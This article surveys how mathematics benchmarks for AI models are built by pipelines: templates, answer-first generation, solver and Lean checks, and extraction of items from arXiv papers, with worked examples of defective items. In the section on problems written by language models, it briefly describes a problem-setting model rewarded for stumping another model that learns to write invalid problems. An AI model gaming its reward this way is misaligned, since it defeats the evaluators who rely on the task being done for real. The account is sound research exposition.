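# Generating mathematics benchmarks at scale: pipelines, quality control and manual review

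## What is a mathematics benchmark, and why generate one by machine?

A mathematics benchmark is a collection of problems that researchers use to measure how well an AI system does mathematics. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply. An item is one problem plus whatever is needed to score it, which for many items is only an answer key, the reference answer on record. A person or a program wrote the key, and it can be wrong. The model under test responds to every item, a scorer marks the responses, and the result is usually a single figure, the share of items the model got right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that these figures shape investment and engineering effort.

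People used to write or collect benchmark items by hand. Over the past two years, several research groups have automated most of this work, using software to turn research papers, older problems or templates into hundreds of new items. One concern is that nobody may have checked them.

### Three kinds of task

The simplest kind is the final-answer item, whose answer is a single number, expression or object that a scorer can compare with a key. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must find how many different pairs he can choose. There is one pair of two yellows and there are six pairs of mixed colours, so the key is 7. The scorer has to accept 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, so some benchmarks use formatting rules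 or computer algebra, and others use a judge, a language model that accepts, rejects or grades an item or a response. The scorer checks only the answer, so a model that reaches 7 by luck gets full credit.

A proof item calls for a full argument in ordinary mathematical language. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) takes its items from lemmas (auxiliary results) in new papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post their work before journals publish it. One such lemma reads "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even." A solver cannot prove this as it stands, because the definitions appear earlier in the paper: F is a function on the positive numbers with F(x) = F(1/x), G(t) = F(eᵗ) and H(t) = G(t) + 1. With these definitions the proof is short: G(−t) = F(1/eᵗ) = F(eᵗ) = G(t), and adding 1 keeps the function even. Including them makes the item self-contained, which means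 that a solver needs nothing from the source. *LemmaBench* takes common undergraduate notions as known and requires the item to define anything more specialised. A proof cannot be checked against an answer key, so either a mathematician, who is slow, or an automated judge, which may be wrong, has to read it.

A formal statement is a theorem in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Here is a small one for the proof assistant Lean:

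```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)
```

The letters a and b stand for integers, ha and hb are the assumptions that each is even, and the claim follows the last colon. The model must supply a proof, which Lean accepts or rejects, so grading needs no answer key or judge. But Lean cannot detect whether the statement means what its writer intended. If the writer had typed a * b instead of a + b, Lean would check proofs of the wrong theorem just as strictly.

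### Benchmarks made by hand

Two benchmarks from 2021 became standard, and they were built differently. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. The team, at OpenAI, thought scraping problems was too prone to error, so it paid freelance contractors, and later a data-labelling company, to write them. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or threw out those where the answers disagreed. Machine generation already played a small part, since contractors received seed questions from the language model GPT-3 and could use them unchanged.

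Hendrycks and colleagues built the MATH benchmark by collecting 12,500 problems from American high-school contests such as the AMC and the AIME. They sorted the problems into seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. Contest organisers had already done the most laborious part by inventing the problems. Researchers also drew on contests for formal benchmarks. According to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), miniF2F consists of 488 contest statements that people translated by hand into three formal languages. More recently, *MathNet* (2026) brought together 30,676 olympiad problems from 47 countries.

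As models got better at contest problems, some benchmark makers turned to specialists. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions. It covers over a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics. Its 500,000-dollar prize pool paid 5,000 dollars for each of the fifty best questions and 500 dollars for each of the next five hundred. Every question first went to several leading models, and only those the models failed went on to two rounds of review by people with graduate degrees. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for review, of which 2,500 made the final set.

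FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is narrower and harder. It has several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians, in fields from number theory to category theory. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Although experts wrote the problems, the set contained mistakes, and Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026.

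### Why automate

A pipeline is a fixed sequence of automated steps that turns source material into items. In *EternalMath*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one that starts from theorems in recent papers. It first produces a template, a problem with variable parameters that can yield many items. In one template, the parameter n must be prime, and each prime gives a different item. For example, a script picks n = 181, puts it into the wording and computes the key, 2¹⁸⁰ × 180!, a number with 384 digits. Hendrycks and colleagues had already used templates, writing 100 scripts that generated about five million exercises for a training collection that accompanied MATH. Now a language model can read a research paper and write the template itself.

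The plainest reasons to generate a benchmark by machine are money and time. For *SOOHAK*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians write a benchmark from scratch. They set aside 260,000 dollars and paid between 36 and 3,623 dollars for each accepted question, and a single problem for the hardest part often took a contributor a day or more. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe ArXivMath, a set of final-answer items from new papers that they produce monthly for their evaluation platform MathArena. One edition takes roughly 100 dollars in model calls and one day of a reviewer's time, and the August 2026 edition had 57 questions. This comparison somewhat understates the work behind ArXivMath, because it leaves out the hours of the mathematicians who wrote the papers, and they did the hard part. The team also skipped July 2026 because it lacked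 the funds to create and evaluate an edition. Speed matters as much as price. Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, argue that writing benchmarks by hand is too slow to keep pace with the models, and that writing new look-alikes of an old benchmark by hand has the same problem. Peyronnet and colleagues, by contrast, could refresh their lemmas every week.

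A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. The remaining differences in score may then reflect a few bad items more than mathematical ability. Saturation comes faster than people expect. MATH and GSM8K no longer separate the best models, although in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues thought that larger versions of the models of the day would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future. Dekoninck and colleagues have also retired their contest benchmarks, and Phan and colleagues gave saturation as their reason for building Humanity's Last Exam. A year of expert labour is a lot to spend on a benchmark that will soon saturate. A pipeline can be run again on harder material, although generated benchmarks saturate too.

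Contamination is the presence of items or their answers in a model's training data, or in sources the model can reach during the test. A score then reflects memory as well as skill, and it is hard to tell how much of each. Contest problems are especially likely to be contaminated because they have been on the web for years. One defence is to keep the problems secret, and Epoch AI has made only twelve FrontierMath problems public. Son and colleagues object that secrecy reduces transparency, since outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the results. A secret benchmark may also be visible to a company whose models it tests. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI, whose models FrontierMath tests, commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see all but a holdout set.

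The other defence is to keep using new problems. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) drew items from research papers and mathematical forums so that it could keep replacing them. The arXiv-based pipelines also rely on new material, because a model cannot have trained on a paper that did not exist yet. Old editions can become training data without contaminating the next one. However, the source paper is public and contains the answer, so Dekoninck and colleagues give the models Python and other software but no internet connection.

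The last reason is to cover many fields. MATH stops at precalculus. Son and colleagues observe that newly written sets tend to be either confined to one area or very small, and their collection, written by 105 contributors, reflects the interests of those contributors. Of its 1,141 questions, 269 are in number theory, eight are in partial differential equations and one is in mathematical logic. A pipeline's operator can instead choose the papers from which questions are drawn. Ma and colleagues sort their papers by the Mathematics Subject Classification, the standard list of mathematical fields, and can restrict a run to one field, such as algebraic geometry. Peyronnet and colleagues do much the same with arXiv's categories.

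### How an item can be bad

None of this helps if the items are broken. The table gives an invented example of each common defect.

| Defect | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Prove that the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational. | √2 and −√2 add up to 0, so no proof exists. |
| Ambiguous statement | In how many ways can six students form two teams of three? | 10 if the teams have no names, 20 if one is red and the other blue. |
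| Wrong key | How many whole numbers are there from 10 to 50, counting both ends? Key: 40. | The answer is 41, so a correct response loses the point. |
| Missing assumption | Prove that if p divides ab, then p divides a or p divides b. | The source had declared p prime a page earlier. With p = 6, a = 2 and b = 3 the claim fails. |
| Guessable answer | Positive numbers a, b and c add up to 3. What is the largest possible value of abc? | Making them equal gives 1, which is right. The hard part, showing that nothing beats it, goes untested. |
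| Answer given away | How many primes are there below 10, given that 2, 3, 5 and 7 are the only ones? | The solver only has to count the list. |

Some of these defects raise a score and others lower it. A guessable answer or a giveaway raises it. Ambiguous wording usually lowers it, and so does a wrong answer key, although a model that makes the same mistake as the key, such as an off-by-one error, gets credit for it. This exception matters more when a language model wrote the key. When a proof item contains a false statement, the effect on the score depends on the judge, which may well accept a fluent proof of it.

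A false statement in a benchmark is a defect only if the scoring treats it as true. Dekoninck and colleagues run a second benchmark, BrokenArXiv, made entirely of statements that recent papers contradict. The model is asked to prove each statement, and it scores well if it points out that the statement is false or at least does not claim to have proved it.

Missing assumptions are a particular risk when problems are extracted from papers, because mathematicians state their conventions once, near the start. People who write problems from scratch also leave things out. Son and colleagues rejected submissions that contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer, and kept some of them to test whether a model notices the flaw. *MathDebugger* (2025), a study of errors in synthetic problems, distinguishes wording that can be read in several ways from wording that is clear but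 omits a condition or a figure. An answer that looks impossible to guess may still follow from earlier work that the source paper cites, and the original MathArena pipeline checked for this.

Truong and colleagues also identify a grading fault, in which the scorer marks a correct response wrong. Finding such cases takes more work than finding a wrong answer key, because a reviewer has to read the models' responses.

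### Generator, checks and reviewer

A pipeline divides the work among a generator, automatic checks and a human reviewer. The generator, usually a language model, writes the items, sometimes with scripts to compute the answer keys. The automatic checks then reject some of the candidates. A check can be a program that runs the script and tests the result, a comparison of answers from several models, or a judge that decides whether an item is self-contained. The human reviewer needs to know enough mathematics to see what the checks missed.

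In the current ArXivMath pipeline, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads a paper's full text and writes a question with an answer. In a separate pass, the same model checks that the paper supports the answer, that the answer is unique and that the question does not reveal it. This is convenient, but the model may repeat a misreading when it checks its own work. Fu and colleagues found that their generator model produced more flawed items in the areas where it was weakest, the same areas a hard benchmark is meant to probe. They took their answer keys from three other models, compared the answers and validated the keys by hand.

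The amount of human review varies widely. At MathArena, a person reads every candidate that survives the checks, corrects it where necessary, and looks at it again after the models have answered, since their responses sometimes expose an ambiguity. Ma and colleagues had experts review a random sample of 100 items, re-deriving each answer from the problem statement alone. Peyronnet and colleagues argue that people are needed only to establish how far the judge can be trusted, and again whenever the judge changes. Under this approach, a new weekly edition could be released without anyone having read any of it.

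## How are problems made from rules, templates and existing problems?

Some pipelines start from a mathematical rule, a template or an older benchmark instead of a research paper. They differ mainly in where the answer key comes from. In the best case, the program has the answer before it generates the problem.

### Starting from the answer

Differentiating a function is routine, while integrating one can be hard or impossible, so a program can create an integration problem by choosing the answer first and differentiating it. Suppose it picks F(x) = eˣ sin²x. The product rule gives F′(x) = eˣ sin²x + 2eˣ sin x cos x, which equals eˣ(sin²x + sin 2x) because 2 sin x cos x = sin 2x. The problem asks for the indefinite integral of eˣ(sin²x + sin 2x), and the answer is eˣ sin²x plus any constant. This answer is correct as long as the program differentiates correctly. A solver who doesn't recognize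 the product rule in the integrand has to integrate by parts several times.

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, produced tens of millions of solved integrals for training a neural network by differentiating random functions, so that each derivative became a problem and the original function its answer. They also tried integrating random functions directly with a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly). But some functions, such as e^(x²), have no integral in terms of the usual functions, and the software fails on others that do. Differentiation is fast and always works, but derivatives tend to be longer than the functions they come from, which skews the collection towards long problems with short answers. These problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21, while direct integration gave problems averaging 19 symbols with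 answers averaging 50. Differentiation also almost never produces a simple problem like the integral of x³ sin x, because its answer has 15 operators and is very unlikely to come up at random. Lample and Charton filled some of these gaps by using integration by parts to derive new integrals from ones they already had. *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines* (2024) still reports too little variety in data made by all of these methods.

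Differential equations can also be generated from their solutions. Lample and Charton, for instance, start from y = x ln(c/x), solve for the constant to get c = x e^(y/x), and differentiate to eliminate c. The result simplifies to xy′ − y + x = 0. Similarly, one can multiply two primes and ask for the factors, or choose a matrix's eigenvalues before building the matrix.

Such an item can still be spoiled because a correct answer can take many forms. Someone who integrates the two terms of the first example separately gets eˣ(1 − cos 2x)/2, which equals the key. *LiveBench* (2024), a regularly refreshed benchmark, includes integrals made from random derivatives and prints one with the key −sin 7 sin 8x − cos 7 cos 8x + tan(5x + 1). Most people would write the equivalent tan(5x + 1) − cos(7 − 8x), so *LiveBench* checks equivalence with SymPy, a computer algebra library. *On the Fragility of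 Tasks under Composition* (2026) uses a scorer that needs no key. It differentiates the model's response and compares the result with the integrand, first by structure, then at random points, then by a symbolic proof with a time limit. The scorer must reject a response that only repeats the question, since differentiating the unevaluated integral also gives the integrand.

Domains cause subtler errors. The derivative of ln x is 1/x, which is defined for negative x although ln x is not, so ln|x| is a better answer key for the integral of 1/x. With limits of integration, the key can be false. The derivative of −1/x is 1/x², and substituting the limits −1 and 1 into −1/x gives −2, but 1/x² is positive wherever it is defined and the integral is infinite. Lample and Charton discard expressions that contain terms such as log(0) or √−2, and they do not simplify √((x − 1)²) to x − 1, since x may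 be less than 1. The chosen answer may also not be the only one. If a program picks x = 2 and asks for the solution of x² = 4, the key omits −2.

All of these faults lie in the program or the scorer, so a mathematician can look for them once instead of reading every item.

### Varying a seed problem

*OMEGA* (2025) uses hand-designed templates for problems about as hard as the AIME and computes their answers by different methods. It lists every case for combinatorics problems, which is as good as a proof if the code is right. It searches a grid for the intersections of functions, which can miss a point where two curves touch between grid points. For some geometry problems, image-recognition software counts the polygons in a picture. Templates qualified only if a program could compute their answers.

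Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, applied variation to university mathematics. They began with 100 seed problems with almost no words: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions. They took 55 of them from existing benchmarks and olympiads and wrote the other 45. By hand, they then added between two and five symbols to each seed and worked out the general answer. A program did the rest, dropping symbols in every combination, replacing them with numbers of up to ten digits, or replacing them with complicated expressions that equal 1. The result is 35,368 items. Here is what happens to one of the limits, as x goes to 0:

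| Change | Expression | Answer | Items of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2 tan(x/2) / x)^(3/x²) | e^(1/4) | 100 |
| Symbols | A · (2 tan(Bx/2) / (Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²) | A · e^(C/4) | 1,348 |
| Numbers | 17 · (2 tan(91x/2) / (91x))^(57·3/(91x)²) | 17 · e^(57/4) | 14,590 |
| Factors equal to 1 | (2 tan(x/2) / x)^((sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx))·3/x²) | e^(1/4) | 19,330 |

The models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, solved an average of 74.6% of the seed problems and 46.8% of the full set. Without code, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 95% to 78%, and its older GPT-4o from 40% to 17%. Scores fell even when every symbol was replaced by the number 1, which leaves the seed problem with some clutter. The overall average needs careful interpretation because more than half of the items contain disguised factors of 1, and nobody would set most of those items in an exam. Shalyt and colleagues defend them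 as a stress test, since similar clutter appears in the middle of long derivations.

They also pasted a seed and its answer into the prompt, to imitate a model that had memorised the seeds. This raised three models' scores on the harder variants by only about 2 to 7 points. Making a fresh set takes under five minutes on one workstation, so they recommend doing so before each new model.

The answer keys are derived from the 100 symbolic solutions that people checked. This is safer than asking software to solve every variant. SymPy solved all the seeds, as expected because the team had validated them with computer algebra, but it solved only 39% of the full set. WolframAlpha returned a false answer for the limit above once the limit contained three symbols. However, about 350 items are based on each seed, so an error in one symbolic solution would spread to many keys. Shalyt and colleagues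 corrected one seed, taken from an existing benchmark, whose answer contained 1/7 instead of 1/8.

People also have to decide which changes are fair. Replacing x²eˣ with x²e^(Fx) in an integral adds one easy substitution, but replacing it with x^(2B)eˣ introduces the gamma function, so the problem then tests something else.

### Problems a solver can check

Word problems need a translation before software can check them. One target is SMT-LIB, a standard language for stating constraints. Take an invented example, in which Anna has three times as many stamps as Ben and together they have 24:

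```
(declare-const anna Int)
(declare-const ben Int)
(assert (= anna (* 3 ben)))
(assert (= (+ anna ben) 24))
(check-sat)
(get-value (anna))
```

Z3, a program that solves such constraints, finds a solution with anna = 18. Adding the constraint that anna is not 18 makes the constraints unsatisfiable, which proves that 18 is the only answer.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the *SMART* benchmark from seven existing problem sets, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to the AIME. They kept 2,000 problems that take at least two steps and that SMT-LIB can express. From each of these seeds they made four kinds of task, bringing the total to 10,000 items. In these tasks, a model must pick out the key information, write the problem in SMT-LIB, work out a bare arithmetic version, and find and repair errors planted in a solution. To make the arithmetic version, GPT-4.1 first translates the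 seed into SMT-LIB. Z3 then computes the result, and the pipeline compares it with the seed's recorded answer, repeating the translation until the two agree.

This check can miss errors because a wrong translation can produce the right number. If GPT-4.1 had written that Anna has 12 more stamps than Ben, the answer would still have been 18. The procedure also assumes that the old key is correct. When the key is wrong, repeating the translation until the numbers match selects one that reproduces the mistake. After Z3 has run, GPT-4.1 turns the SMT-LIB back into an arithmetic question, a step Z3 does not check. Human reviewers read a random 10% of these questions, and if the sample is not good enough, the pipeline regenerates the poor portions and the reviewers draw another sample.

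Of the 22 models, OpenAI's o3 did best on the strictest measure, passing all four kinds of task for 65% of the seeds, and GPT-5 reached 61%. On the original questions, GPT-4.1 got 59% right and Phi4, a far smaller model, got 90%. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to be that much worse at mostly school-level problems. Hou and colleagues match answers by fixed rules, so formatting may account for some of the gap.

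*Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) instead generates problems in symbolic form, computes the answers with a solver, and then translates the problems into English. The pipeline mostly uses SymPy because problems written in SMT-LIB tended to become unnatural prose when translated.

A stronger check is to demand a proof of the answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, have a language model rewrite GSM8K and MATH problems with new numbers, conditions or settings. Another model translates each rewrite into Lean, a third searches for a proof, and the pipeline keeps the item only if Lean accepts the proof and the proven answer is the one the problem asks for. Zhou and colleagues compared the outcome with three earlier rewriting methods:

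| Method | How it changes a problem | Correct keys, GSM8K | Correct keys, MATH | Rewrites produced, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | A model writes a similar question | 87% | 80% | 100% |
| ITD | A model rewords it and keeps the calculation | 89% | 81% | 100% |
| VarBench | A program puts new numbers into a template | 95% | 87% | 59% |
| RePro | A model rewrites it and Lean checks a proof of the answer | 100% | 100% | 59% |

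For Auto-Dataset and ITD, the share of correct keys fell from around 90% on the easiest MATH problems to between 75% and 80% on the hardest. A benchmark with one wrong key in five cannot distinguish between strong models. RePro's 100% applies only to the items that survived filtering, which a prover had to be able to handle. So few items based on AIME problems got through that Zhou and colleagues left that set out. A language model still judges whether the formal statement matches the English, and it has to approve each translation three times in a row. Zhou and colleagues audited 2,400 rewrites from all four methods by hand and agreed with the automatic verdicts every time.

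### Theorems generated in matching pairs

*Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids translation errors by generating a formal statement and an English one from the same data. Experts write one template in Lean and one in ordinary text, and a program fills in both. If the two templates agree in meaning, so does every pair of statements they produce.

Their first family of problems uses Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The task is to prove that a given machine eventually stops, or that it runs forever. No algorithm can decide this for all machines, but for very small ones mathematicians have worked out the maximum number of steps that any of them can run before stopping. With four states the limit is 107 steps. The program runs each machine for one step more than the limit,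 and any machine still going will never stop. This establishes whether each statement is true before a model tries to prove it.

The second family mixes ordinary arithmetic with operations on binary digits. For example, x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2(x ∧ y), where ⊕ marks the positions in which two numbers have different digits and ∧ marks those in which both have a 1. The program generates an expression that always equals zero and moves some of its terms to the other side of the equals sign. To confirm that the two sides are equal, it splits each into four pieces, for the positions where both digits are 1, only x's is, only y's is, or neither is, and compares the weights of the pieces. In the example, both sides have the weights 2, 1, 1 and 0. Two sums of terms like these are equal exactly when their four weights match, so the check rules out a wrong answer key.

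DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best of the theorem provers tested, proved 57.5% of the 200 Turing machine statements within 16 attempts each. It proved 12 of 100 equations in the second family with a library of helpful lemmas and none without it. The models tested date from early 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. OpenAI's o4-mini picked the right lemma in 352 of 356 single steps but completed at most four of 100 whole proofs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can do the individual steps but cannot plan a whole proof. That may be so, but a few of the proofs needed no planning. The team had banned tactics that pass the problem to an outside solver, yet the successful equation proofs printed in the paper used one. The answer keys were correct here, but a person needed to check the rules of the test.

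### Problems written by language models

The most flexible method is to ask a language model for problems. The model can write about any field, but its problems aren't guaranteed to be valid, and asking for hard ones makes invalid ones more likely. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in a common setup, where one model writes problems and is rewarded whenever another model fails to solve them. No model can solve a problem that has no valid answer, so the first model learns to write invalid problems.

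Lai and colleagues' remedy is a verifier that checks each problem and its answer first. If it rejects them, the setter gets no reward. For integrals the verifier is SymPy, which differentiates the proposed answer. For example, the setter turned the function −1/x into the integral of (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|))/x², whose answer is −sin(ln|x|)/x. No such test exists for mathematics in general, so another language model acts as the verifier, and Lai and colleagues accept that it will make some mistakes. They mainly wanted training material, so they tested the problems by training a small model on them. Its score on competition integrals rose from 29% to 51%, compared with 31% under an earlier method without an independent verifier.

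Fu and colleagues generate problems that target a model's weaknesses. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 each MATH problem five times and kept the ones it got wrong every time. A second model proposed explanations for these failures, such as that Llama fails on modular arithmetic and divisibility, and a program scored each explanation by how well it predicted which problems Llama got wrong. Llama then wrote new problems to fit the best explanations. It solved 45% of the new modular arithmetic problems, against 77% of MATH, so the method can find a weakness.

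The other results are less impressive, with Llama solving 90% or more of the new problems for six of the ten explanations tested. Each set had only 20 problems, so the true rate behind the 45% could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Fu and colleagues report that the better-scoring explanation led to harder problems at all five levels of detail they tried, but at two levels the difference was a single problem. They acknowledge that the wording or length of the problems, rather than the concept in the explanation, may have caused the failures.

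Simpler tools don't diagnose a model's weaknesses first. BenchMaker (Yuan and colleagues, 2025), for example, expands a user's request into detailed multiple-choice questions. Fu and colleagues object that automatic methods are often tied to a single format like this, and that few look for the concepts a model finds hard. Multiple choice also makes guesses more likely to be correct.

### Which fields allow a guaranteed key?

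An answer key is correct by construction when an operation is easy in one direction and hard in the other, or when a program can check every case. Calculus, differential equations, the algebra of polynomials and matrices, elementary number theory, finite combinatorics and small machines all have problems of these kinds. Much of modern mathematics does not, because a typical question in functional analysis or algebraic geometry asks whether something holds for every object of a certain kind, with no easy operation to reverse and no finite list of cases to check. Some problems in abstract fields still qualify. In topology, for example, a program can compute the homology groups of any shape built from finitely many triangles. A benchmark of problems with guaranteed answers will therefore cover fields unevenly and favour calculation within each field.

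Depth is harder to get than variety. A program can produce a million integrals, but a model that solves them all has shown little beyond skill at integration. Templates drawn from research theorems are meant to combine a computed answer key with a deeper source, but they rely on a model to read the theorem correctly. Models can write problems on any subject and in any style, but someone has to establish each key separately, and the evidence from rewritten MATH problems suggests that this gets less reliable as the problems get harder.

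## How are final-answer problems extracted from research papers?

A pipeline that starts from research papers has to find results with a checkable answer, then write questions that keep all the conditions attached to that answer. Most theorems have no such answer. For example, if a paper proves that every graph of some kind contains a loop through all its points, a problem based on it could only ask for the proof, unless the paper also proves that every such graph has exactly n² of these loops, in which case the problem could ask for that number.

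Three teams have described their pipelines in enough detail to follow a theorem from the paper to the finished item.

### From theorem to question

For RealMath, Zhang and colleagues downloaded the LaTeX source of mathematics papers on arXiv, the marked-up text from which a paper is typeset, and pulled out the theorems. OpenAI's o3-mini then picked the theorems with one exact answer, turned them into questions and threw out the trivial ones. This is what happened to 4,000 papers from May to September 2022:

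| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Papers found | 4,000 |
| Papers with usable LaTeX source | 3,922 |
| Theorems in those papers | 14,747 |
| Theorems with one exact answer | 407 |
| Questions with answers | 401 |
| Questions left after the triviality filter | 280 |

Fewer than 3% of the theorems qualified, and the pipeline needed about fourteen papers for each question it kept.

The instructions to o3-mini allow exact formulas, unique maxima and minima, exact numbers of solutions, and if-and-only-if conditions in which one side is a specific value. They exclude approximations, inequalities, claims that two structures are the same, and claims that something exists without saying what it is. Inequalities are excluded because answers to them are hard to score. For example, one rejected theorem states that a certain constant is always less than 1/2. The answer "less than 1" would also be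 correct, and checking whether "less than 0.4" is correct could require new mathematics.

One theorem that qualified is about Peisert graphs, which are built from finite number systems with q elements, where q = p^(2t), t is a positive integer and p is a prime that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. By the theorem, the graph contains q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48 triangles, and the question asks for this number as a function of q. A specialist can check the answer quickly, because the graph has q(q − 1)/4 edges, each edge lies in (q − 5)/4 triangles, and each triangle has three edges. The question omits the theorem's conditions that p is prime and t is a positive integer, but this does no harm because the solver also receives the paper's text up to the theorem.

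Omitting a single word can make a problem's answer wrong, though, as in the first example that Zhang and colleagues give. The theorem states that, for even n, there are n²/4 + 1 orderings of the numbers 1 to n that are "shallow", "centrosymmetric" and "123-avoiding". The printed question leaves out "shallow" and asks for the number of 123-avoiding centrosymmetric orderings.

For n = 4, six orderings are both centrosymmetric (the first and last entries add up to 5, as do the middle two) and 123-avoiding (no three entries increase from left to right): 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321. The answer key gives 5 because it counts only shallow orderings, which excludes 3412, but the question omits the word "shallow". An ordering is shallow if the total distance its entries have moved equals the number of pairs in the wrong order plus the smallest number of swaps that sorts it. In 3412, each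 entry has moved two places, for a total of 8, but four pairs are in the wrong order and two swaps sort it, which makes 6. A model that answered the printed question correctly would be marked wrong. The word may be missing only from the paper's introduction. The error is easy to miss because the question reads naturally and the formula comes from a correct theorem.

Some rules for writing questions lead to guessable answers. If a theorem states that two complicated expressions X and Y are equal and neither has a simple form, the instructions are to ask for X − Y, so the answer is 0. If a theorem states that an equation has a unique solution but doesn't give it, the question is how many solutions there are, and the answer is 1.

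The triviality filter is supposed to catch such cases by having a model discard questions whose answer is easy to guess or already visible in the context. The answer is often visible because papers often announce their main result informally in the introduction, which the solver sees. The filter removed 121 of the 401 questions, or 30%.

Giving the solver most of the paper takes care of undefined notation, but it also changes what is being tested, because the solver sees the lemmas that lead up to the theorem. On a companion set from computer science papers, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 42% with the context and 22% without it. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the questions models could answer only with context required the definition of a symbol, while others required the paper's intermediate results.

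The full mathematics set covers more than 9,000 papers from nine months. The team read every item, removed 35 that had no unique answer, and kept 633, or about 70 per month of papers.

### From theorem to template

For EternalMath, Ma and colleagues collected about 400 recent papers from leading journals and arXiv, looking for results that say how to compute something from given inputs. Four "agents", each a language model with its own instructions, then did the work:

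1. The classification agent gives each paper up to three subject codes, using the authors' own codes where they exist, and drops papers on history, education and other general topics.
2. The template agent picks out theorems that a program can evaluate. For each one it writes the wording of a problem with variable parameters, the values those parameters may take, a solution in words and a solution in code.
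3. The code agent turns the template into a Python script that generates the items and their keys.
4. The validation agent runs the script and discards problems that crash it or break the template's rules.

The team allowed only two or three templates per paper. It also discarded output if the model's average probability per token was below about 37%. This probability measures confidence in the wording, so a misread theorem can still pass the filter. The final set had 891 templates. Ma and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the suitable results they identified became usable problems, at a cost of less than $10 in model calls per finished problem.

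Another filter removed problems that were ambiguous, rested on unstated assumptions or had several answers. A duplicate filter searched for identical text in collections such as GSM8K, the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, then compared meanings using a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It dropped any candidate whose similarity to a public benchmark problem was above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Finally, the team gave the candidates to five leading models several times and dropped the problems that all five solved every time. It labelled the rest hard if at most one model succeeded, medium if two or three did, and easy if four or more did.

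#### The published example

The team shows in full how it arrived at the problem whose answer is the 384-digit number 2¹⁸⁰ × 180!. It started from a theorem by Mahdi Ebrahimi in the *Journal of Algebra*. The theorem concerns a graph with one point for every ordering of the numbers 1 to n, where two points are joined if a single cycle through all n numbers turns one ordering into the other. The energy of a graph is the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues, which are numbers computed from the table of which points are joined. According to the theorem, when n is prime the energy of this graph is 2ⁿ⁻¹ × (n − 1)!.

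The template agent made n the parameter, allowed primes from 5 to 400, and described the graph without naming the paper or using its notation. One of the template's rules contradicts the range for n by accepting only 5, 7, 11 and 13. The contradiction did no harm because the script has a longer list, which includes 181, the value it picked.

One line of the script computes the key by evaluating the formula in the theorem. The script never builds a graph or calculates an eigenvalue. The checks are that n is on the list, that the code runs and that the result is positive. If the template agent had copied 2ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹, every key would have been double the correct value and would still have passed. Ma and colleagues say that running code gives their items intrinsic verification, but here it verifies only the arithmetic.

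Small cases would have been a better check, because a wrong exponent would show up immediately. For n = 3 the graph consists of two separate triangles. Each has eigenvalues 2, −1 and −1, so the total energy is 4 + 4 = 8, which matches the formula's 2² × 2! = 8. For n = 5 the graph has 120 points, which a laptop can handle easily, and the answer should be 384.

The formula is right, and someone with a graduate course in algebra could derive it without Ebrahimi's paper. The eigenvalues come from the characters of the group of permutations, a standard set of functions on the group. Only n of the characters are non-zero on a cycle through all n numbers. Each of these adds (n − 1)! times its dimension to the energy, and the dimensions are the binomial coefficients "n − 1 choose k", whose sum is 2ⁿ⁻¹. This argument doesn't need n to be prime. So the item tests textbook material, although it comes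 from a new paper. The duplicate filter can't catch this because it compares candidates with benchmark problems, not with textbooks. The instructions also forbid problems that a solver can answer by putting numbers into the paper's formula, but the template's own solution identifies the graph and then puts numbers into the formula.

A model can still get the item wrong. One printed response gives 4 × 180! because the model worked out the case n = 3, where 2ⁿ⁻¹ equals 4, and assumed that the factor stayed the same.

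#### How a difficulty filter collects bad items

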